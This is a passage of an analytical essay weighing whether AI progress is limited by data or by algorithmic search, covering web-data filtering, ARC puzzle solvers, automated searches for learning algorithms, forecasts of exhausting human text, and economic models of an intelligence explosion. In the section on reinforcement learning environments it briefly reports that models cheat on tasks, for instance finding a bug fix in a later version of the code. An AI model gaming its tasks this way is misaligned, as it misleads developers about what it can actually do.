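| Google's translation from Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
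| IBM Watson's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet's recognition of objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's play on 29 Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | 2.7 |

He suggests that the algorithms had long been available but suitable data had not. But he picked well-publicised successes, so the list leaves out large datasets that produced no breakthrough and algorithms that worked soon after someone proposed them. Including the transformer would have weakened the pattern. Google published it in 2017, and within about a year it led to two influential language models, BERT and the first GPT.

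His choice of dates also favours his conclusion. He counts an algorithm's age from its earliest ancestor, although in most of the six cases the winning system used a later variant. He counts the age of Watson's text from its last update, although Wikipedia was ten years old by then. He dates the Atari data to two years before DeepMind's result, when software that made the games convenient for research appeared, but most of the games came from the late 1970s and the 1980s. If you dated the algorithms by their final versions and the data by its origin, the data would be older than the algorithm in several cases.

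A breakthrough soon after a dataset appears doesn't prove that the dataset was the limit, because people tend to build a dataset for a task once they think a solution is within reach. Computers had also become more than a thousand times faster between the first of these breakthroughs and the last, if their speed doubled every two years. GoogLeNet trained on the same photographs as the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, so its improvement over that network must have come from its design, its training or more computation.

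Morris tells a similar story about more recent systems in Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He lists four breakthroughs and argues that each let developers learn from a new source for the first time at large scale:

| Breakthrough | New source |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks, 2012 | ImageNet's labelled photographs |
| Transformers, 2017 | Text from the whole web |
| Training on human preferences, 2022 | People's judgements of a model's answers |
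| Reasoning models, 2024 | Programs that check answers, such as calculators and compilers |

He says the basic methods were older and that another design might have worked if nobody had invented the transformer. He chose the four breakthroughs himself and admits that they fit the pattern only loosely. They don't include AlphaZero, which used no human data.

Two of the four cases fit the search view at least as well. The web was more than twenty years old when transformers arrived, and compilers had existed since the 1950s. Both sources were available earlier, but researchers lacked either a workable method or enough computation to learn much from them at scale. This is the reverse of Wissner-Gross's account, in which the algorithms already exist and the data is missing.

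The experiments are also relevant to Morris's claim that other designs would have worked as well. Based on the curves of Gundlach and colleagues, developers who stayed with LSTMs would have needed hundreds of times as much computation by 2023 to reach the same loss. They might eventually have found another design that scaled as well, but they would have had to search for that one too.

Morris's best evidence is that researchers spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network, and it ended up performing about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. He infers that a dataset limits how much anyone can learn from it. But two designs can perform equally well without either being near that limit, and contestants training on a fixed corpus have since done much better than a standard transformer.

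### Whether filtering data is a search

"Better data" can mean newly collected information or a better selection from existing data. Li and colleagues did only the second. They started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 3.8 trillion, less than 2%.

The researchers found the best selection by trial and error. In each of 416 experiments, they tried a way of extracting, cleaning or filtering the text, trained a model on the result with a fixed recipe, and scored it on a set of tests. They kept what worked. Human judgements of a page's quality were of limited use. The best filter was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words, trained on carefully chosen examples of good and bad text.

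Researchers follow the same procedure when they look for a better learning algorithm, but looking for better data can take less computation. The smallest models took 26 hours on one processor, while a model with 7 billion weights took at least 3,700. Li and colleagues compared ten datasets at both scales, and the correlation between the small and large models' scores was 0.84. When they used models of intermediate size instead of the smallest, it rose to 0.98. Small experiments were therefore a good guide to which data would suit a larger model, but they can miss design changes whose benefits appear only at scale.

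By the data-processing inequality, a filter can't add facts to a corpus. If filtering makes a model much better, the useful information was already there and nobody had found the right way to select it, which in this dispute counts as a failure of search. Most of the corpora in Patel's experiment are selections from Common Crawl, so a large part of its twelvefold gain from data may support the search view. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that automated researchers could make many such improvements by testing one selection after another.

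| Improvement | Where the useful information comes from | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A better filter for an existing crawl | Pages the developer already had | Search |
| A better network design | The same training data | Search |
| More pages, or pages on new subjects | The outside world | Data |
| Solutions written by paid experts | The experts | Data |
| Text written by a stronger model | Whatever that model learned from, and its computation | Depends on the case |

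Most of the disagreement is about the last row. A commenter on Byrnes's essay counts artificial training data as progress in algorithms, because better algorithms produce it, as when a program learns Go by playing against itself. That is reasonable for self-play, but less so when a small company trains on the output of a large company's model, because that output draws on data the small company lacks.

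The problem that Reed raised about learning algorithms also applies to filtering, since researchers can't compare data selections for tasks that have no tests. A filter can only select from pages already in the crawl, so the gains from better selection must eventually run out for any fixed collection.

Applying the 2025 filter to pages that were already on the web in 2019 would be a direct way to divide the twelvefold gain. Nobody appears to have published that experiment, but the work of Li and colleagues comes fairly close. Their archive stops at the end of 2022, and several of the public datasets they compared also came largely from Common Crawl. By their own measurements, which Gundlach and colleagues summarise, the new selection was about ten times as efficient.

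## Experiments in automated search for programs

In those filtering studies, people proposed each candidate and computers only scored it, but computers can also propose candidates. Some automated searches look for a program that solves one puzzle from a few examples, and others look for a better learning algorithm. Their successes support the search view only to the extent that they came from computation rather than from knowledge that people had already supplied.

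### A puzzle with a hidden rule

In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to test how well a system copes with tasks it could not prepare for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then sees one more first grid and has two attempts to produce its partner exactly. In one of these puzzles, light-blue lines divide each grid into nine boxes. The answer keeps the lines and colours the boxes like this:

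| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Black | Red | Black |
| **Middle** | Yellow | Magenta | Green |
| **Bottom** | Black | Blue | Black |

The lines fall in different places in each example, so the solver can't copy an earlier answer. It has to infer that a box's colour depends on its direction from the centre.

### Trying every program in a small language

One way to solve such puzzles is to design a small programming language for them and try every program in it. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe a suitable language, although they built it to generate puzzles. Each program picks out one object in the grid, transforms it and draws the result. There are 50 ways to pick the object (the largest, say, or the one with the most holes), 48 transformations, 27 ways to draw the result and two definitions of when cells belong to the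 same object. That makes

$$50\times48\times27\times2=129{,}600$$

programs, so specifying one takes 17 bits. A solver can run each program on the example pairs and keep any that reproduces every answer. At 1,000 programs a second, this takes just over two minutes.

If a rule consists of two such programs run one after the other, there are 17 billion candidates, and the search takes 194 days. With three programs, it takes 69,000 years. Much of that effort is wasted on programs that behave alike. When Nguyen and Trinh tested 89,600 programs from a larger version of their language, no two had the same instructions, but 39% behaved just like another program, apart from rotations and reflections.

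Trying every program was still enough to win the first ARC contest, in 2020, with a score of about 20%. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) reports that a combination of such methods could already solve nearly half of the puzzles in 2020. But these methods searched languages whose operations people had designed by hand. A language in which "mirror this object" is a single instruction has a strong inductive bias towards the kinds of rules that appear in ARC. The same search in a general-purpose language such as Python would have to go through far more programs.

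### Letting a model propose the programs

In 2024 Greenblatt had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write 2,048 Python programs for each puzzle. He ran them on the puzzle's examples, used the ones that worked, and scored 43%. The score rose by roughly the same amount each time he doubled the number of programs. Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize contest with Chollet, estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle, nearly 50,000 times as many as Greenblatt used.

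The value of a guide can be expressed in bits. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely candidates, and the guide proposes the right one with probability $q$ on each attempt. The guide has then supplied

$$\log_2 N-\log_2\frac{1}{q}\ \text{bits}$$

For the two-step programs above, $\log_2 N$ is 34 bits. If a model writes the right program once in 2,048 attempts, the search supplies 11 of those bits and the model supplies the other 23. The model learned about programs and pictures mostly from text and code that people wrote.

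Knoop and Chollet made a general argument for combining gradient descent with program search. Gradient descent copes well with enormous numbers of possibilities but needs many examples, while program search needs very few examples but has too many programs to try. They compared the solution to chess, where a player's intuition picks out a few promising moves and the player then calculates where those lead. A neural network could likewise suggest where to search, or turn a picture into objects for a program to work on.

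They also argued that language models could not do this alone, because a model only retrieved programs it had memorised. One of their examples was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Models could decode it with shifts that are common online but failed with unusual ones. Knoop expected an outsider to win the contest and believed a model with 7 billion weights and fewer than 10,000 lines of code could do it.

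### Learning from a single puzzle

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) used no training data except the puzzle to be solved. For each puzzle, their system, CompressARC, starts with a new network of 76,000 random weights and looks for a short description of the whole puzzle, including the missing answer. The idea is that the shortest program that prints the known grids will probably also fill in the missing one sensibly.

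Trying all programs in order of length would take too long, so Liao and Gu found a measure of length that gradient descent can reduce. The network turns a code into a guess at every grid in the puzzle, and training minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

$$\text{bits in the code}+\text{bits needed to correct the known grids}$$

A pattern that appears in every pair takes fewer bits to describe once than to correct in each grid, so minimising bits favours general rules. The sum leaves out the weights, so it only roughly approximates the length of a program.

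On the puzzle with nine boxes, the network was copying the light-blue lines after 50 training steps. By 350 steps it had matched the colours to the directions, and by 1,500 it had stopped improving. Liao and Gu then examined the code and found the positions of the lines and a table that paired each direction with a colour, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. A standard image network trained on the same few grids solved 0.75%. The data was the same, so the improvement came from a better learning method, as the search view would predict. But people found that method, using the public training puzzles to decide what to build into it. The network treats rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and it has ready-made operations such as shifting a picture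 by one cell. It fails where it lacks a suitable operation; for instance, it can extend a pattern a short distance but not a long one. A few examples can therefore be enough for a learner whose designers have built in the right bias.

### What raised the scores on harder puzzles

In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. Scores rose quickly:

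| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of that year's contest | 24.0% |
| Late 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that revises its answers | 54% |
| 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

OpenAI reported the last figure itself, in the results table in *GPT-6 Astra*. The contest winner also worked under much tighter limits than the commercial models, at about 20 cents a puzzle.

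Search at test time, meaning computation spent on the puzzle itself after training, clearly accounts for part of the rise. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* notes that models grew about 50,000-fold in scale between GPT-2 and GPT-4.5, yet the score of models that answer without reasoning first rose only from 0% to about 10% on the easier ARC-AGI-1. In late 2024, o3 scored 76% on those puzzles by reasoning at length, at a cost of about $200 each, and 88% at over $20,000 each. (OpenAI had also trained that version on most of the public training puzzles.)

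The same pattern appears on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loop the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Nguyen and Trinh cite ARC Prize's tests of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, which scored 22.8% on its low reasoning setting and 42.4% on a much higher one. The weights were identical, so the higher score came from the extra reasoning.

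However, more spending at test time doesn't explain the improvement from one model to the next. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.2% on its low setting at $1.68 per puzzle. Prices are only a rough guide to computation, but most of that gain probably came from training.

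Training on puzzles made for the purpose could be the reason. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer might do this. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few hidden ones would be truly new to the model. ARC Prize's staff believe that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. As evidence, they quote reasoning in which a version of Gemini 3 used ARC's numbers for colours, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This shows that the model knew ARC data, which has been public since 2019, but not that anyone had generated millions of puzzles. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much such training raised the scores.

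Nguyen and Trinh could measure it for a small model. They took NVARC's model, which has 4 billion weights and had trained mostly on artificial puzzles, and tested further training on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles:

| Change to the small model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0% |
| Further training on 1,920 sets of real puzzle examples | 31.7% |
| The same, with better use of the four processors | 33.1% |
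| Real examples plus 95,993 new artificial puzzles | 28.6% |

Scores varied by about two percentage points between identical runs, so even the gain from real puzzles is modest. The artificial puzzles apparently didn't help. They may have been too unlike the real ones, since the answer had the same shape as the starting grid in 10% of their examples, compared with 70% in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set. The model had also already seen many artificial puzzles, so the experiment shows little about how much the first hundred thousand had helped.

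Nguyen and Trinh raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 26.8% to 44.0% within a twelve-hour limit, mostly by changing how the system used its time. The system made one long attempt at every puzzle before retrying any, and after each answer it wrote a program to check the rule against the examples. But the unmodified model had scored 42.4% without a time limit, so the new procedure mostly recovered performance lost to the limit.

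Researchers have repeatedly found that search at test time has a large effect on any one model's performance. The effect of training the leading models on purpose-made puzzles remains unknown. To measure it, a developer would have to train the same model with and without such puzzles and give both versions the same time per puzzle.

Knoop and Chollet were right that progress needed both quick guesses and step-by-step search, but wrong about where it would come from. Large commercial models have the highest scores, and they do much of their searching in ordinary language as they reason, rather than in a language designed for the puzzles.

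Explicit programs have returned, now written by the models themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra invented a compact notation to record the rules of the benchmark's games and plan its moves. When it could also run code, it built a separate set of tools for each game. In a maze game, it started with a program to find a path, added rules for combat and then modelled the moving patrols.

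Astra also needed little experience of each game. With OpenAI's own memory features, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Extra reasoning made little difference in that set-up, raising the score from 96.7% with no reasoning to 98.6% at the maximum. With a simpler interface that kept only the model's own notes, the maximum setting raised the score from 35.2% to 62.7%. The gain from search at test time therefore depends on the memory available to the model.

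### Searching for learning algorithms

Checking a program on an ARC puzzle takes a fraction of a second, but scoring a learning algorithm requires a training run. Partly for this reason, Byrnes argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that people would design the learning algorithm of any future human-level AI. He pointed out that people had invented, understood and programmed every well-known learning algorithm.

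Byrnes thinks automated search is best for programs that are quick to run but too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, can take weeks to run but rest on a few simple principles. He accepted that automated search is useful for adjusting the settings of an algorithm people have designed. He also allowed that there might be exceptions, but knew of none that had produced leading results.

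The most ambitious attempt at that time was *AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google. Their search started from empty programs, each with separate parts for setting up memory, making predictions and learning from each example. It added, removed and altered instructions at random, choosing from about 65 basic mathematical operations, and kept the programs that did best on small image-recognition tasks. Good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion. The search rediscovered a simple neural network trained by gradient descent, along with refinements such as averaging the weights over time. This is an impressive result for a search that relies on random changes, but researchers already knew these methods.

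Google DeepMind's *FunSearch* (2023), by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues, replaced random changes with a language model's suggestions. People wrote most of a program and left one crucial function for the model to improve. A computer scored each version, and the best ones went back into the model's prompt. One problem was to place as many points as possible in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line. After about a million suggestions, FunSearch found an arrangement of 512 points. The previous record was 496.

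Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Alexander Novikov and colleagues, can rewrite whole files of code and needs thousands of suggestions instead of millions. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method based on work from 1969. It also made a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. The results got worse when the team removed the evolutionary loop or used only a smaller language model, so both the search and the language model guiding it contributed.

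These systems improved mathematics and code, but neither produced a major new learning algorithm. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind came closer in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the formula that determines how a system changes after it sees the results of its actions. Oh and colleagues replaced much of that formula with a neural network. They used the network to train many game-playing agents, measured how well the agents played, and adjusted the network by gradient descent to train better agents.

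The resulting rule beat the leading human-designed rules on 57 Atari games and also worked well on games not used in the search. The search used about 600 million steps of play per game, which the team compares to running three ordinary experiments on the full set of games. It needed so little computation because gradient descent extracts a detailed correction from each run, whereas AutoML-Zero got little more than a single score from each.

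This result weakens Byrnes's claim, because an automated search has now produced a leading learning algorithm. Contrary to what he expected, the rule is stored in a network's weights, where people can't easily read it. But people designed much of the framework, including the kinds of predictions each agent makes and how the rule receives information about later rewards.

The search also depended on data. A rule discovered in simple grid worlds did much worse than the one discovered on Atari games, and a larger and more varied set of games produced a better rule. Reed's worry that researchers need varied problems to find a good learning algorithm therefore seems to apply to automated searches too.

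### Language models that improve training code

A language model can also work more like a researcher, by reading the code for a training run, suggesting a change and testing it. In one such task, which Anthropic uses to evaluate its models, the model is given code that trains a small language model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Anthropic reports that the average speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

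Such a speed-up mostly shows skill at writing efficient code. A program that does the same training 52 times faster learns no more from each example, so it would not help a company that has run out of data. But experiments would take less computing time, which could speed up the search for algorithms that learn more from each example.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford tested whether language models could find better training methods as well as faster code. The models proposed ideas, and an automated system ran them and reported the results. Within ten rounds, the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but people competing on the same task had already brought it down to about two minutes.

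Karpathy found that gains of this kind carried over to a larger model. In March 2026 he left an AI agent to improve the training of nanochat, his small language model, for about two days. He had already spent a long time tuning the code by hand, but the agent tried about 700 changes on a 12-layer network and found about 20 that helped. When he applied them to a 24-layer network, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

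That is encouraging, but the larger network was still tiny by commercial standards, and Karpathy ran the test himself. There appear to be no independent tests at the scale of leading models. The nearest comparison is AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini, where a 23% improvement to one calculation saved 1% of the total time. Small experiments can also make an idea look worse than it is, so an agent that tests every idea on a small network might discard one that, like the transformer, helps mainly at scale.

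### A cheap score and a trained guide

All these searches need a score that is quick to compute. Karpathy's agent could try hundreds of changes because each test took minutes.

The score must also be reliable, because a search that tries thousands of candidates tends to find any that score well for the wrong reason. Nguyen and Trinh point out that a program can reproduce every example in an ARC puzzle and still give the wrong answer for the new grid. Mathematics suits automated search because a computer can check exactly whether three points lie on a line, but few jobs have such a check.

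Most of the recent searches also rely on a model trained on human text to guide them. Random changes could in principle have produced every program that AlphaEvolve wrote, but they might have taken longer than the age of the universe. AlphaEvolve's language model made the search practical by proposing changes like those a good programmer would try, which it learned to do from a vast amount of data. AlphaEvolve's success is therefore not evidence that search would be enough without that data.

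A defender of the search view can reply that the guide's training text didn't contain the answers. Nobody had written down the method with 48 multiplications, and finding it required no new facts about the world. The same guide can help with many problems. This is a good argument when people have already written about the subject at length and a computer can check the result. Chollet and colleagues give much the same two conditions for tasks that current AI systems can reliably automate.

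Searching for programs can also improve the language model that guides the search. Chollet and colleagues describe SOAR, a system for ARC puzzles that trains a language model on its own attempts to write programs. The model then makes better suggestions in the next search, which produces more attempts to train on. After several rounds, the model's knowledge comes partly from human text and partly from computation, and the system's final score does not show how much each contributed.

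## Forecasts and expert judgement about the limit ahead

The language models that guide automated searches learned mostly from human-written text, which is in finite supply. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, estimates the stock of public human text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. On current trends, the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030.

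### How much human text is left

The range matches one from June 2024, which Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* explains. Epoch's central estimate of the stock of text was 300 trillion tokens, which excludes text too poor to train on and allows for training on the rest more than once. Epoch projected demand both by extending the past growth of training sets and by estimating how much text future models would need, given a forecast of their computation. Combining the two projections gave an 80% chance that developers would exhaust the stock between 2026 and 2032.

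A rough version of the second projection takes only a few lines. Training needs about six operations per weight for each token, and the Chinchilla proportions call for about 20 tokens per weight. A model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion weights and need

$$6\times(1.5\times10^{13})\times(3\times10^{14})\approx2.7\times10^{28}$$

operations. Epoch's own figure is $5\times10^{28}$, which it expected developers to reach in 2028. The difference hardly matters, because the computation in the largest runs grows four- to fivefold a year. The text needed grows with the square root of the computation, so it roughly doubles each year. Even if the true stock is ten times Epoch's estimate, the date moves by only about three years.

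Developers may run out of text sooner because they often exceed the recommended Chinchilla ratio of text to network size to make the finished model cheaper to run. Epoch calculated that exceeding the ratio by a factor of five would exhaust the stock by 2027, and by a factor of 100 by 2025. Meta used a factor of ten for one of its Llama 3 models.

The size of the stock also depends on how strictly developers filter it. Common Crawl alone probably holds more than 100 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), but Li and colleagues' best filter kept only 3.8 trillion. Qwen3's training set is nine times that size, so by this standard the best web text has already run out. New writing won't help much. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, estimated that the data on the internet was growing by 7% a year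 while training sets were tripling.

In 2022, Epoch's researchers expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They changed the forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than books and papers, and that models can usefully train on the same text several times. The first finding raised the estimated supply fivefold, and the second raised it another two- to fivefold. Better methods therefore enlarged the usable stock at least tenfold in two years, although the total amount of text had grown little.

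Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop when the text runs out. Larger networks could keep learning from the same text for a while, and images, audio and video might expand the public stock tenfold or more, if training on them proves as useful as training on text. Developers can also generate data. For DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, people supplied tens of millions of tokens of problems and checkable answers, and training produced trillions of tokens of attempted solutions.

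### What developers buy instead

Companies now buy and sell problems of this kind. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting in which a model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain's January 2026 article for Epoch draws on interviews with 18 people at companies that build these environments or train models on them.

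Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product such as the messaging app Slack. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task, so training on a bad task can waste more money than the task itself cost.

Interviewees worried most about models that cheat. A model that has to fix a bug, for instance, may find the solution in a later version of the same code. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty, and several interviewees wanted models to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time. Even at 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 27% chance of containing no success. One founder said that finding experts to write tasks wasn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work was. Some contractors may have a language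 model write the tasks for them.

Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough for half a million tasks at $2,000 each. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research computation in 2026. Epoch wrote in 2024 that spending on data should overtake spending on computation if data became the bottleneck. By these figures, data spending hasn't overtaken computation spending, but spending is a poor measure of scarcity if quality control limits how many good tasks anyone can buy.

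The interviews partly support the data view, since developers still depend on people for problems and graders. But many of the interviewees sell environments and so have a reason to call them essential. One of these sellers said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less, which suggests that companies will need tasks from many fields unless the training method improves.

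### Forethought's case for a better learner

Forethought expects the training method to improve enough to remove most of this need. In arguing this in September 2026, it distinguished three kinds of data shortage. A developer may lack more of the data it already has (quantity), better demonstrations of the same skills (quality), or examples of skills missing from its data (coverage). A training set that contains finished financial models but no record of anyone building one has a gap in coverage.

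Forethought also divides the future into three periods. AI systems first become as good as people at AI research. They then produce a software intelligence explosion, in which they improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Afterwards they learn the jobs in the rest of the economy. Forethought considers four ways in which data might prevent this:

| Possible obstacle | Forethought's reply |
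|---|---|
| Each job requires millions of examples | A better learning algorithm would need no more than a person does |
| Training sets can't keep growing exponentially | Better software achieves the same results with less data |
| People can't supply data better than their own best work | AI can make such data by thinking for longer and checking the results |
| New methods arrive without a body of human writing about them | AI can write its own practice material |

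On the second obstacle, Forethought argues that researchers can use the same dataset in every experiment, although they need more computation to run more experiments. This answers the possible objection that research itself has relied on ever more data.

For jobs in the wider economy, Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras. In four months they would collect over 300 years of experience. That is plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, but no single recording would be longer than four months. A recording could show a manager hiring someone, but not whether the new employee performed well two years later.

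Companies might also refuse to share their records with an AI developer that could sell the resulting system to competitors. Forethought thinks most would agree to a deal in which the system works only for them, and that competition would pressure the rest. It concedes that bargaining could fail even when everyone could gain. In its example, three firms each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, they earn $9 in total, but if only two sell, the third earns $4. An equal split of the $9 gives each firm $3, so each has a reason to hold out. Forethought still guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

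### Whether the learner would transfer

All of this depends on whether an algorithm developed inside a data centre could learn jobs outside it. Forethought accepts that trained models transfer badly but argues that learning algorithms transfer well. Besides AlphaZero, it cites the transformer, which researchers developed for language and then used for images, sound and robots, and the human brain, which evolved among hunters but can learn string theory.

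These examples show that wide transfer is possible, but they are all successes picked in hindsight. Many learning algorithms that worked on one kind of problem never worked well on another. AlphaZero's games also had exact rules, unlimited practice and clear results, so going from chess to Go is a much smaller step than going from Go to nursing. The human example is also weaker than it looks, because people designed modern jobs, textbooks and notation to suit human learners.

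Oh and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They used automated search to discover a learning rule, and the rule was better when the search used more varied games. A learning algorithm, like a trained model, can therefore be too specialised, but variety in the search helps.

Forethought proposes that researchers develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, then test it on very different ones, such as an online role-playing game, accounting software or an old government computer system. They would add a few real jobs to the tests and keep the methods that transfer best. Evolution never selected for an ability to learn accounting, but a company can measure how well a method transfers to new tasks and deliberately search for methods that transfer better.

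A search scored this way would favour methods that cope with unfamiliar tasks, but only when they are unfamiliar in the ways its tests cover. Digital tasks tend to give quick results and let the learner start again after a mistake. If every test is like that, the search would not favour a method that can learn from one ambiguous result a year. Researchers would also have to keep finding new tests, because a method chosen over many rounds for its score on the old ones may work well only on those.

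The distinction between models and algorithms is also less clear for one of Forethought's most promising routes, learning from the context window. Forethought expects language models to become far better at this, but the ability comes from training and is stored in the weights, so it could fail on unfamiliar jobs as other trained skills can. Forethought calls it an in-between case. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever become as sample-efficient as human learning, so this route matters more to its forecast.

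### Research beyond human writing

Forethought concedes that the last two obstacles in its list would slow progress. Today's models learned about transformers from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, as well as the original paper. If an AI system invents something as important, none of that extra material will exist yet. The system might be as good as people at using old methods but worse at using its own. It could write a large and varied set of examples, but that would take computation, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text.

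Data quality raises a similar problem. Developers can now improve their data by filtering out bad examples or paying experts for good ones. Once AI is better than the experts, neither method will be enough, and the system will have to spend time producing work better than any it has seen. Forethought thinks this is possible because checking a difficult answer is often easier than finding one.

Forethought says that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each would slow every step by about the same factor. If one improvement would otherwise take four months and the next one month, making both take 50% longer would stretch them to six months and six weeks, so the second would still be much faster. But the factor could grow if advanced work becomes harder to check as it moves further beyond what people understand. If the second improvement took six times as long instead,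 both would take six months, so progress would not accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data made the explosion take more than twice as long, but it has no measurements to support that limit.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a more basic objection. Good researchers develop a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and in a fast-moving field they have to update it from little evidence. If AI needs human-like sample efficiency to do the same, the explosion can't start until AI already has the sample efficiency that the explosion is supposed to produce. Forethought partly allows for this. It expects AI to match people at research while still learning less efficiently, by working faster and in greater numbers. But it says a lack of data about skills such as research judgement might significantly delay AI's reaching that level.

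### Ideas or experiments

More automated researchers would help only if they had enough computation to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another by an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If researchers' work $L$ and computation for experiments $K$ matter equally at the start, a standard formula for total research effort is

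$$F=\left(\tfrac12K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+\tfrac12L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

With computation held constant, adding researchers multiplies research effort by these amounts:

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean researchers could largely make up for a shortage of computation, for instance by designing better experiments.

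Whitfill and Wu then assumed that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models is what matters. As those models grew, each such experiment became more expensive even though chips became cheaper. On this assumption the estimate is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra computation. The same companies' choices therefore fit either the top or the bottom row of the table.

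The data are also sparse, with only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. If the true ratio changed over time, either estimate could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model of the subject, leaves out the limit on experiments.

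Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to choose a value for $\sigma$. They ask how much each improvement in AI must speed up research for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and their condition is

$$r\times x\times6.5>1$$

Here $r$ is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and $x$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point. The 6.5 describes how much efficiency raises the index; tripling efficiency adds about seven points. They estimate that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, so $r$ is 1 and $x$ must exceed about 15%.

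Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from a model in early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 index points between an early 2025 model and a 2026 one, which gives about 9% per point. They conclude that progress isn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the gain per point seems to be rising. They also think the staff overestimated the gain.

The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of past progress. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now guesses, and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If efficiency rises only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is over 40%. Some past gains also came from better data or appear only in larger models, so they may not continue if data and computation are fixed. Forethought says that gains depending on larger models could "very plausibly" block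 an intelligence explosion, but counts this as a limit on computation.

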